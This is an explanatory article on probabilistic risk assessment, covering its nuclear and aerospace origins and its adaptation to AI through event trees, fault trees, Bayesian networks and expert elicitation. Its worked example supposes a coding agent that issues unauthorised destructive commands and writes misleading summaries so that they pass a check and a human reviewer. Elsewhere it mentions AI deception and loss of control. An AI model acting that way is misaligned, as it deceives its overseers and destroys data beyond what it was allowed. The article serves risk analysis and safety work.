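# Probabilistic risk assessment and quantitative risk models for AI

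## What probabilistic risk assessment is and how it began

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a system is to cause serious harm and how bad that harm would be. Analysts use it mostly when a disaster is too rare to estimate its probability from past cases alone. They break the disaster into smaller events, such as a burst pipe, a pump that fails to start or an operator who misreads a dial. They give each event a probability and combine the probabilities into an estimate for the disaster. Engineers developed the method for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors between the 1950s and the 1970s, and it is now routine in American nuclear plants. Since 2024 researchers have been adapting it to harms from artificial intelligence.

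### Three questions and a table

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), a paper by two engineering consultants, is the source of the definition of risk that most of the field uses. In their account, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario. A scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x* make up a "triplet", and the risk is the complete set of triplets, R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}. This set can be written as a table, such as the following invented one for a warehouse that stores flammable chemicals.

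| Scenario | Yearly frequency | Loss | Frequency × loss | Yearly frequency of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small spill | 0.1 | $100,000 | $10,000 | 0.1111 |
| Spill that closes the site for a month | 0.01 | $1 million | $10,000 | 0.0111 |
| Fire that destroys the building | 0.001 | $10 million | $10,000 | 0.0011 |
| Explosion that damages the neighbourhood | 0.0001 | $100 million | $10,000 | 0.0001 |

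A yearly frequency is the average number of times an event happens in a year, so 0.1 means once in ten years. A probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The two are nearly equal for rare events, so an event with a yearly frequency of 0.001 has a probability of about 0.001 of happening in any given year. They differ for common events, because an event that happens three times a year has a frequency of 3, while a probability cannot exceed 1.

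The frequency of a scenario is usually calculated by multiplication. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) gives the rule used in nearly every PRA calculation: p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A). The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A has happened. Suppose a fire starts in the warehouse once in fifty years (0.02) and the sprinklers fail in one fire out of twenty (0.05). A fire that the sprinklers fail to stop then has a yearly frequency of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, the figure in the third row. The calculation needs the sprinklers' failure rate during fires, which can be much higher than their failure rate in routine tests. If fires tend to burn through the cable that powers the sprinkler pump, the sprinklers might fail in half of all fires, and the frequency rises tenfold to 0.01.

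Adding up the fourth column gives the expected loss of $40,000 a year, which is what the owner would lose on average over a very long time. This is a sensible figure for a budget, but it leaves out most of what the owner would want to know. Every row contributes $10,000, although the spill is a nuisance and the explosion might put the company out of business. Kaplan and Garrick call the popular formula "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason, and Paté-Cornell adds that an average is inadequate for a decision maker who gives extra weight to extreme losses.

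The last column contains information that the average leaves out. Each entry is the sum of the frequencies from that row down, so the warehouse has roughly one chance in 900 per year of losing $10 million or more. Plotting these figures against the size of the loss gives an exceedance curve, which shows the yearly probability of losing at least a given amount. Kaplan and Garrick treat the whole curve as the risk, and they call for a family of curves because the analyst is also unsure of the frequencies.

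They also separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. The liner is a safeguard, which is anything that protects against a hazard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it.

The explosion in the bottom row may never have happened at any warehouse, so the figure of 0.0001 needs explaining. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a degree of belief. To define the scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a blindfolded person would have that the coupon they are about to draw is numbered 632 or lower, and it means the same thing when applied to a horse race or a reactor. On this view, a shortage of data is not an objection to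 the method, because without enough data, they write, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability".

The argument shows that people can express ignorance in numbers, but it does not settle whether anyone should act on them. Kaplan and Garrick also hold that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same figure, which is hard to reconcile with the early attempts to estimate how often a reactor might fail.

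### Nuclear power

Through the 1950s and most of the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, judged reactors safe largely without calculating probabilities. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how engineers chose a set of accidents they considered credible, designed the plant conservatively to survive them, and put several layers of protection between the fuel and the public. The last layer was a containment building, meant to hold in the radioactive material if the other layers failed.

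In 1953 the director of statistics at General Electric's plutonium works in Hanford, Washington, proposed to quantify the risk of a disaster by treating it as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examining each link and combining the results. PRA takes the same basic approach. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company concluded eight months later that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not understand each other's fields.

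WASH-740, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, estimated that a very bad reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts, who put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. A 1965 update estimated worse consequences because reactors had grown larger. The AEC also commissioned a formal estimate of the probability, but the contractor could conclude only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second attempt, which combined judgement with failure data, gave a chance between one in a hundred million and one in ten thousand trillion. The staff thought both estimates were useless, and the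 AEC did not publish the update.

Regulators could do without an estimate of the probability of a major accident as long as they could count on containment to hold. In 1966, during reviews of large new reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York, experts recognised that a melting core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment building too. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the molten mass would keep going to China. Wellock quotes Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as saying that regulators could no longer call the damage described in WASH-740 impossible. They had to argue that it was possible but extremely improbable, and so reactor safety "became 'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'"

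Nobody yet had a dependable way to show how improbable a reactor accident was. General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, had drawn attention to the problem with an estimate that included common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

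By 1971 a senator, a federal court and the new Environmental Protection Agency were pressing the AEC about accidents. In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce a proper estimate of the risk. Hanauer had doubts and asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published it later that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400.

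Rasmussen's team traced thousands of possible accidents with event trees, which follow an initial failure forward through the systems that might stop it. They estimated how likely each system was to fail with fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused the failure. Bell Labs had devised fault trees in 1962 for the ballistic missile programme. Breaking accidents down this way let the team use records for pumps, valves and pipes, which they needed because no American commercial reactor of this type had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years of operation.

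The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, and expected the typical melt to kill fewer than one person. For the consequences they worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population, which gave an exceedance curve for each plant:

| Deaths soon after the accident | Yearly probability per plant |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
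| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |

The core-melt figure was a shock. Wellock writes that regulators had long assumed a figure of one in a million, and that Rasmussen had offered roughly that number, based on little more than judgement, to get the study approved. The sources of the risk were just as surprising, since most of it came from small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures, and little from the giant ruptures that designers had focused on.

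The executive summary simplified the findings for the public by comparing reactors with air crashes, dam failures and earthquakes. It noted that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. Critics objected that the air-crash figures came from records, while the reactor figures came from a highly uncertain model. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in September 1978. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. It believed that the study greatly understated the margin of error, which the summary had put at a factor of five either way. It attributed this to thin data, doubtful statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures.

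The NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response on 18 January 1979 (Hendrie, 1979). The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could use the technique to rank accident sequences or compare designs, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. Many people who build such models for AI would recognise this position of using a model without relying on its overall estimate.

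Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators shut down pumps that they needed. WASH-1400 had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small loss of coolant made worse by human error. Bartel cautions against giving the report too much credit, because Rasmussen's team had analysed a pressurised-water reactor of a different make and had not listed a sequence in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps.

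The accident nevertheless revived the method. The NRC funded research on human error, fires and earthquakes, where the Lewis group had found the study weak. Garrick, the co-author of the 1981 definition, describes the studies of the Zion, Indian Point and Seabrook plants in the early 1980s as part of a new direction in safety analysis. In December 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, which covered five plants and used 15 more years of data. Its results were similar to those of WASH-1400, but its risk estimates were somewhat lower.

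Nuclear analysts now divide the work into three levels, which the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2016) describes. Level 1 estimates how often the core suffers damage, Level 2 how much radioactive material then escapes, and Level 3 the deaths, illness and economic loss that follow. The estimates become less precise at each level, because factors such as wind are harder to model than equipment such as pumps. American plants update their models regularly. *R&D Roadmap to Enhance Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools* (Miller, Hess and Smith, 2020) cites an industry finding that the average modelled core damage frequency fell about tenfold in 30 years. Actual core melts are far too rare to show a trend.

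### Aerospace

According to Boyer (2018), of the Johnson Space Center, NASA experimented with fault trees and early PRA during the Apollo programme, considered the resulting risk too high, and stopped using numerical risk estimates until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The Apollo estimates probably were too high. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) attribute this to analysts who used conservative values where they should have used averages. Such errors compound when probabilities are multiplied. If analysts double each of five probabilities to be safe, the product is 32 times too large.

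The shuttle's designers then worked without risk analysis and trusted good engineering to make the vehicle safe. Jones (2018), in *NASA's Understanding of Risk in Apollo and Shuttle*, calls the decision to abandon numerical risk analysis the ultimate cause of the shuttle disasters. The evidence doesn't easily support so strong a claim. Jones accepts that a mistaken decision to launch led directly to the Challenger accident, and Paté-Cornell and Dillon mention small shuttle risk studies from before it, so some numbers were available. Less controversially, managers had underestimated the danger, and NASA adopted PRA afterwards to get better failure probabilities, as Jones (2015) reports in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*. NASA's own manual for the method, begun after Challenger, borrowed heavily from nuclear practice, which had itself taken the fault tree from the missile programme.

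### Why AI researchers took it up

Laws and voluntary commitments now call on the developers of the most capable AI models to assess catastrophic risks, but mostly leave the method open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that writers on AI catastrophe had worked out detailed scenarios but seldom attached probabilities to them. This made it hard to compare scenarios or decide which safeguard to fund first. The paper names WASH-1400 as a particular inspiration, because that study had estimated the risk of a disaster with no track record by breaking it into parts that had one. However, Jackson and colleagues also think that AI fits the classical method poorly.

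PRA is harder to apply to AI partly because AI's capabilities are open-ended. Rasmussen's team could narrow their search because a reactor can release a large amount of radioactivity only by melting its fuel. A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent single route to harm. The same system can write software, answer questions about viruses and act on the internet, and it can make mistakes that look like correct answers. Classical PRA assumes that analysts can specify most failures in advance. In an adaptation of PRA that Jackson and colleagues summarise, Wisakanto and colleagues try to compensate by searching through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of action category by category. They report risk bands instead of the probabilities a reactor analyst would give.

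AI also changes quickly. Reactor designs changed slowly enough for operators to build up failure records, but WASH-1400 still warned readers not to multiply its figure by 1,000 to get the risk from 1,000 reactors in the year 2000, because later plants would be different. That study took three years. An AI model may have several successors in that time, each changing what an attacker can do and how easily defenders can respond.

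Almost anyone may use an AI model, and some users intend harm. Human error contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, but the operators there were few, trained and trying to prevent an accident. Tests of what a model can do measure the hazard, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. To estimate the risk, an analyst also has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are, what tools they can connect it to and which safeguards they would face.

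## Drawing the paths to harm with trees and networks

Before drawing a tree or network, an analyst has to decide exactly what to estimate: which loss counts, who bears it, over what period, and compared with what. Suppose a company lets a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software commands with little supervision, work on its live systems. The agent may delete data that nobody asked it to delete. The company could ask how many times a year it should expect to lose customer data permanently because the agent issued an unauthorised destructive command. That question has a numerical answer, unlike "How dangerous is the agent?"

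Small changes to this question can greatly alter the answer. The word "permanently" excludes every outage that ends when staff restore a backup, and those will be far more common than permanent losses. An estimate of 0.001 losses a year for one company means about ten a year across 10,000 similar companies, so a regulator might worry about a risk that each company could reasonably accept. The comparison is the easiest part of the question to forget. Engineers also delete databases by mistake, and an agent that takes over some of their work prevents some of their mistakes while adding its own. A manager deciding whether to adopt the agent needs to know how much it would change the risk from the baseline, which is the risk at the same company without the agent.

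The analyst also has to say which AI system the estimate covers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to record the system's version, the tools it can use, its safeguards and the period the estimate covers. They also ask assessors to state whether the estimate is for a single build or a whole product line, including versions that do not exist yet.

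### Event trees

The company's event tree starts from an initiating event, the unauthorised destructive command. At each safeguard the tree splits into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails.

All the numbers in this example are invented. The agent issues 20 unauthorised destructive commands a year. An automatic permission check compares each command with a list of rules and misses 5% of the destructive ones. A human reviewer looks at whatever passes the check and wrongly approves 10% of the destructive commands. If a command runs, staff try to restore the data from backups, which fail 1% of the time. The tree has four possible endings:

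| What happens to the command | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks it | 20 × 0.95 | 19 |
| The check misses it and the reviewer rejects it | 20 × 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.9 |
| It runs and staff restore the data | 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| It runs and the backups fail | 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 | 0.001 |

The last row gives the company its answer of 0.001 losses a year, or one in a thousand years. The company can use the other rows to check the model long before it suffers a permanent loss. The reviewer should catch about one destructive command a year, and staff should have to restore data about once in ten years. If staff are restoring data every few months, something in the model is wrong.

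### Fault trees and bow-ties

A fault tree works backwards from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, which here is the permanent loss of data. The NRC published the original guide to the technique, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981). NASA issued its own version, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002).

Gates join the events in the tree. With an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen. If there are two events below, A and B, the probability of the event above is p(A) × p(B given A), or p(A) × p(B) if A and B are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. With an OR gate, the event above happens if at least one of the events below it happens. For two events, its probability is p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B). Subtracting p(A and B) avoids double-counting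 the cases in which both happen.

An OR gate models the failure of the company's backups, which fail if the copy is corrupt (0.6%) or if the agent can reach the copy and delete it too (0.4%). If these are independent, the probability of failure is 0.006 + 0.004 − (0.006 × 0.004) = 0.009976, or about 1%. Analysts often skip the subtraction when the probabilities are this small, but with 60% and 40%, addition alone would give 100% instead of the correct 76%.

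The full tree has an AND gate at the top, with four inputs: the agent issues a destructive command, the check misses it, the reviewer approves it, and the backups fail. Analysts then reduce the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the top event, so that removing any one of them would prevent it. This tree has two:

| Minimal cut set | Losses a year |
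|---|---|
| Command issued, check misses, reviewer approves, backup corrupt | 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.006 = 0.0006 |
| Command issued, check misses, reviewer approves, agent can reach backup | 20 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.004 = 0.0004 |

The company can use the list to decide what to fix. Putting the backup out of the agent's reach would remove the second row and reduce the risk by 40%. Halving the reviewer's error rate would reduce the risk by 50%, because the reviewer appears in both rows. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, recommend using minimal cut sets this way to choose which failures to quantify and reduce first.

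A bow-tie diagram joins the two kinds of tree at a critical event. The left side shows the event's causes and the safeguards that might prevent it, and the right side shows its consequences and the safeguards that might limit them. For the company, the critical event could be a destructive command running on its live systems, which happens 0.1 times a year. The check and the reviewer would go on the left and the backups on the right.

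Touzet and colleagues sketch a much more ambitious bow-tie, in which the critical event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The left side includes causes such as deceptive behaviour and rapid self-improvement, and safeguards such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. The safeguards on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown. The sketch is a useful overview of the subject, but it would be difficult to quantify. A permission check has a failure rate because it handles a countable stream of commands, but it is much less clear what a failure rate would mean for an inspection tool.

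Gates also require each cause to be either necessary or sufficient, and many causes are neither. In another illustration, Touzet and colleagues use a disinformation campaign that destabilises an election as the top event. They suggest OR branches for precise targeting of voters and for recommendation algorithms that spread the material. Strictly read, an OR gate means that either of these is enough to destabilise the election, when presumably each only makes it more likely. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that events in a fault tree either happen or do not, and stress that the tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic.

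### Safeguards that fail together

So far we have treated the permission check and the human reviewer as independent safeguards. Suppose instead that both rely on a short summary of each command, which the agent writes itself. The agent might summarize a command to delete a customer database as "removes temporary files". If that summary gets the command past the check, it will often get it past the reviewer too.

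If the reviewer wrongly approves 50% of the destructive commands that the check misses, the company should expect 20 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005 losses a year, or one every 200 years, five times the earlier estimate. The reviewer might still catch 90% of destructive commands in a general test, but in daily use the reviewer sees only the commands that got past the check, and a disproportionate share of these have misleading summaries.

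This is a common-cause failure. Engineers often handle such failures among identical parts with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each part's failures caused by something that disables the whole group. If each of *n* parts fails with probability *Q*, all of them fail with a probability of about β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ⁿ. The second term covers independent failures that happen to coincide and is usually small. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, leaves out that term and calls the model the most basic of its kind.

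The company might use the model to decide whether to keep a second backup. If the two copies failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a hundredth of the probability for one copy. But 0.4 percentage points of the 1% failure rate come from the agent being able to reach the backup, and a password that opens one copy may well open the other. In that case β is 0.4, and both copies fail with probability 0.004 + 0.006² = 0.004036. The second copy then reduces the risk by only about 60%. A third would make almost no further difference, and giving each copy its own password would help far more.

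The beta-factor model is crude. It assumes that a shared cause disables every part, so it cannot represent a fault that disables only two copies out of four. It also needs a value for β, and there are few records from which to estimate one for AI systems and the people who supervise them.

Common causes can also link separate organisations. If 10,000 companies run the same agent, they should expect ten losses a year between them whether or not the losses are connected. But one faulty update could cause many years' worth of losses in a single week, which would be much more serious for insurers or the wider economy. Wisakanto and colleagues say that current research has a crucial gap in methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems.

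### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent the misleading summary directly. It is a diagram with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend on which. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. Jackson and colleagues credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalising the method.

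In the company's network, arrows run from the summary to the check and from the summary to the reviewer. Suppose the company tests both safeguards on a large sample of destructive commands and sorts the results by whether the summary was accurate. These invented results fill in the tables:

| Summary | Share of destructive commands | Check misses the command | Reviewer wrongly approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
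| Misleading | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| Accurate | 90% | 0.5% | 5% |

Overall, the check misses 4.95% of commands and the reviewer approves 10%, so testing each safeguard separately would give almost the same figures as before. Both fail on the same command in (0.10 × 0.45 × 0.55) + (0.90 × 0.005 × 0.05) = 2.5% of cases, compared with only 0.5% if their failures were independent. Multiplying by 20 commands and a 1% chance of backup failure gives 0.005 losses a year. This matches the estimate for the shared summary, but the network also includes the cause of the joint failures.

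A network also lets the analyst update the probabilities when new evidence arrives. Before anyone has looked at a destructive command, the chance that its summary is misleading is 10%. If the analyst learns that the check missed the command, that chance rises to 0.045 / 0.0495, or 91%, and the chance that the reviewer will approve the command rises from 10% to about 50%. If someone then reads the command and confirms that the summary is accurate, the reviewer's chance of error falls to 5%. Jackson and colleagues point out that analysts can use the same procedure to revise a risk estimate after a benchmark test, a red-teaming exercise or a real incident.

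Networks also suit causes that raise the probability of harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. In the election example, an arrow from the recommendation algorithm to the outcome could mean that amplification raises the chance of success from, say, 2% to 3%.

The main drawback of a network is the number of probabilities it needs. A yes-or-no variable that depends on *k* other yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2ᵏ rows. If the reviewer's error rate depends on the summary, the time of day, the length of the queue and the reviewer's experience, its table has 16 rows. Ten influences would make 1,024, and somebody has to supply a probability for each row. Jackson and colleagues report that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated figures for such tables, and that large networks are also slow to compute. Analysts can shrink the tables by assuming a simple rule for how the influences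 combine, but they then have to justify the rule. Touzet and colleagues add that the arrows themselves are a strong assumption and difficult to validate.

A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain a loop. At the company, reviewers who approve commands quickly may encourage their colleagues to give the agent more work, which lengthens the queue and makes the reviewers rush even more. The analyst can represent this loop by copying every variable for each week and drawing arrows from one week to the next, but the network soon becomes very large.

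### An adaptation for general-purpose AI

The coding agent has one job and a short list of safeguards, so an analyst can draw its tree in an afternoon. The main difficulty with a general-purpose model is deciding which trees to draw. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, designed their "PRA for AI" framework for this problem. They preferred "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, so they deliberately chose breadth over precision.

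Assessors begin with the system's "aspects", which fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or writing code
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry or computer security
- affordances, meaning the inputs, connections and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature where harm could occur

Assessors consider one aspect at a time, holding the others fixed, and ask what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level. For the coding agent, an assessor might imagine the widest access the agent could plausibly get and realise that it includes the backups. Assessors also consider harm from both competence and incompetence. A competent agent might find an administrator's password and use it to finish its task, while an incompetent one might mistake the live database for a test copy.

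The assessors then trace pathways between these aspects and harm, working in both directions. They might work forwards, as in an event tree, from write access to a deleted database and then to customers who cannot prove what they are owed. They would also work backwards, as in a fault tree, from the customers' loss to everything that could cause it. Wisakanto and colleagues also list ways harm can spread or grow along a pathway, such as small errors accumulating or many organisations adopting similar models. More thorough versions of the assessment use this list to generate further scenarios.

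Next, the assessors place each scenario in a severity band and a likelihood band. The six severity bands run from "marginal but non-trivial", which begins at one death or $10 million of damage, to "globally catastrophic", which begins at 500 million deaths. Most of the nine likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The top band runs from one in ten to certainty, and the bottom band covers anything below one in a trillion. The published scale has no band between one in 100 million and one in a trillion. To choose a likelihood band, assessors split the scenario into steps and combine their conditional probabilities. In a simple case, these are the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse leads to harm.

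Test results can help assessors estimate the probability of a step. For example, if red-teamers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence, after considering how closely the test resembled real use.

A spreadsheet converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. Suppose losing the customer data would cost the company $20 million, which falls in the lowest severity band. At 0.005 losses a year, the risk level is 3. At 0.001, it is on the border between 2 and 3, so the fivefold difference from the misleading summaries would change the risk level by at most one.

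The results go into a report card, along with a log of the assumptions and evidence behind them. For each group of aspects, the card shows the highest risk level of any scenario. This keeps the worst pathways visible, but ten scenarios at level 5 produce the same level on the card as one, whereas a reactor analyst would add their frequencies. When members of a team still disagree after discussing their reasons, the framework uses the highest estimate. Paté-Cornell and Dillon attributed the Apollo programme's inflated estimates to a similar preference for cautious values. The report card is therefore better suited to finding pathways that deserve closer study than to measuring a system's total risk.

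Wisakanto and colleagues intend the risk levels to be comparable between systems, although they concede that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. When they described the framework in 2025, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, and they had not yet published full case studies. It will be hard to know how much a risk level depends on who does the assessment until separate teams assess the same system and compare their results.

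### Harm without a failed part

Some systems engineers have a deeper objection to trees. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose work Touzet and colleagues cite, argues that safety is a property of a whole system, so analysts cannot establish it by examining each part separately. The parts may all work as designed and still cause harm in combination.

This could easily happen at the company. Suppose the agent has permission to delete storage that nobody has used for 90 days, and it deletes an old archive. The permission check correctly allows the deletion, and the reviewer correctly confirms that nobody has opened the archive for months. The backup system erases its copy after 30 days, as designed. When the accountants need the archive for the annual audit in the spring, it no longer exists. The company has lost data permanently, but the fault tree has no branch for the loss, because the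 command was authorised and no safeguard failed. Leveson's followers search for such cases with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which they look for unsafe instructions and missing feedback instead of broken parts.

AI may make the problem worse. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that analysts cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can do with a power grid. They also note that an AI system may find and exploit ways around its safeguards that nobody had listed.

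An analyst who has thought of the archive problem can still add a branch for it, because Stamatelatos and colleagues allow any relevant event into a fault tree, including human and software errors. The PRA for AI framework also includes a search for interactions. In its more thorough versions, assessors consider whether each pair of aspects could open a new path to harm, make an existing one worse or change its nature. Twenty aspects make 190 pairs, which is manageable, but they make 1,140 groups of three. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend drawing on known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

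The reply works better for drawing interactions than for finding them. A tree or network can contain almost any path to harm that someone has thought of, but checking pairs would probably have missed the archive problem, which depended on a deletion rule, a backup schedule and an annual audit together. After adding the branch, the analyst would still need to estimate how often such a loss happens. The error rates of the check and the reviewer would not help, because neither made an error.

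## Getting probabilities from experts and combining them

When there are no failure records to calculate a probability from, analysts usually ask experts. If they simply ask a group for a number, the answer is often the opinion of whoever is most senior or speaks first. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure meant to avoid this. The NRC uses it for parts of its reactor models, and AI risk models rely on it more heavily because they have fewer records.

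### An elicitation from start to finish

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small elicitation in enough detail to follow each step. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, wanted to know how much an AI model would help a criminal group create malware and install it on a large company's systems. Their baseline was the group's chance of success without AI, which professional forecasters in another study had estimated at 25%.

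The researchers used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, as a risk indicator. They ranked the puzzles by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one, and picked five with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked what the group's chance of success would be if this were the hardest task its AI model could solve. Each answer was conditional on the group having already tricked its way into the company's network and being able to get round the model's safeguards, so an analyst can multiply it by the probabilities of those earlier steps, as in an event tree.

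The researchers invited twenty specialists in both AI and computer security. Eleven accepted, two of them could not attend, and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The participants met online in two small groups, and colleagues from the same organisation were put in different groups. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down a private estimate, five minutes to discuss one another's figures, and two and a half minutes to revise.

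On the easiest puzzle, one expert began at 75% while the other six were between 25% and 35%. After the discussion, this expert moved to 30%. The expert may have corrected a misreading or just conformed to the group. Two experts did misunderstand the question, and the researchers later dropped them, leaving five.

The wording was also unclear, and participants asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the puzzle every time or had managed it once. SaferAI later settled the last point in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) by telling experts to assume that the model succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The puzzles went from easy to hard, which may also have affected the answers, since some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time.

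The experts thought that the AI models of late 2024 raised the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Experts in the pilot study gave a single number each time. In SaferAI's later procedure, they give four: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. An expert might answer 20%, 50%, 35% and "80% sure". People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for a range with a fixed confidence level. Letting them choose the range first is supposed to reduce this. The experts also get practice exercises, and superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction, question them about their reasons.

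Getting estimates from experts takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a ransomware model with ten inputs, which nine experts estimated at five levels of AI capability. Each expert had to give 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, in the first round. The nine were a convenience sample (people the researchers could readily reach). Murray, Barrett and colleagues say that one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work, which is partly why SaferAI has also tried using language models as simulated experts.

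Baseline figures also need expert review, and a tired reviewer could easily approve whatever they are sent. To test for this, SaferAI secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the result comes from only one reviewer.

### Four ways to run a panel

SaferAI follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts talk to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, but they do not have to agree. The analyst combines their revised estimates mathematically.

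IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds. After each round they see the group's answers and reasons, usually without names, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a prominent expert, but the experts can't question one another directly.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) combines experts' judgments through a group discussion. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, explain that each expert first gives private figures for a quantity, including a median and quartiles. A facilitator turns these into probability curves and shows them to the group, which then tries to agree on a single curve. Experts with different views may struggle to agree, so the recommended approach is to ask them what a rational, impartial observer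 would believe after hearing the discussion, rather than what they believe themselves.

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do better on "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. Suppose two experts each give a median and quartiles for 20 quantities. These figures divide the scale for each quantity into four ranges, and each range should contain the true value about five times in 20. Alice's counts are 6, 4, 5 and 5. Bob's are 8, 2, 2 and 8, so the true value fell outside his two middle ranges 16 times rather than the expected 10, which is a sign of overconfidence.

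The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst first calculates 2 × 20 × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *s* is the observed share of answers in each range and *p* is the expected share, here 0.25. The result is 0.4 for Alice and 7.7 for Bob. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of ranges) converts these into scores of about 0.94 and 0.05.

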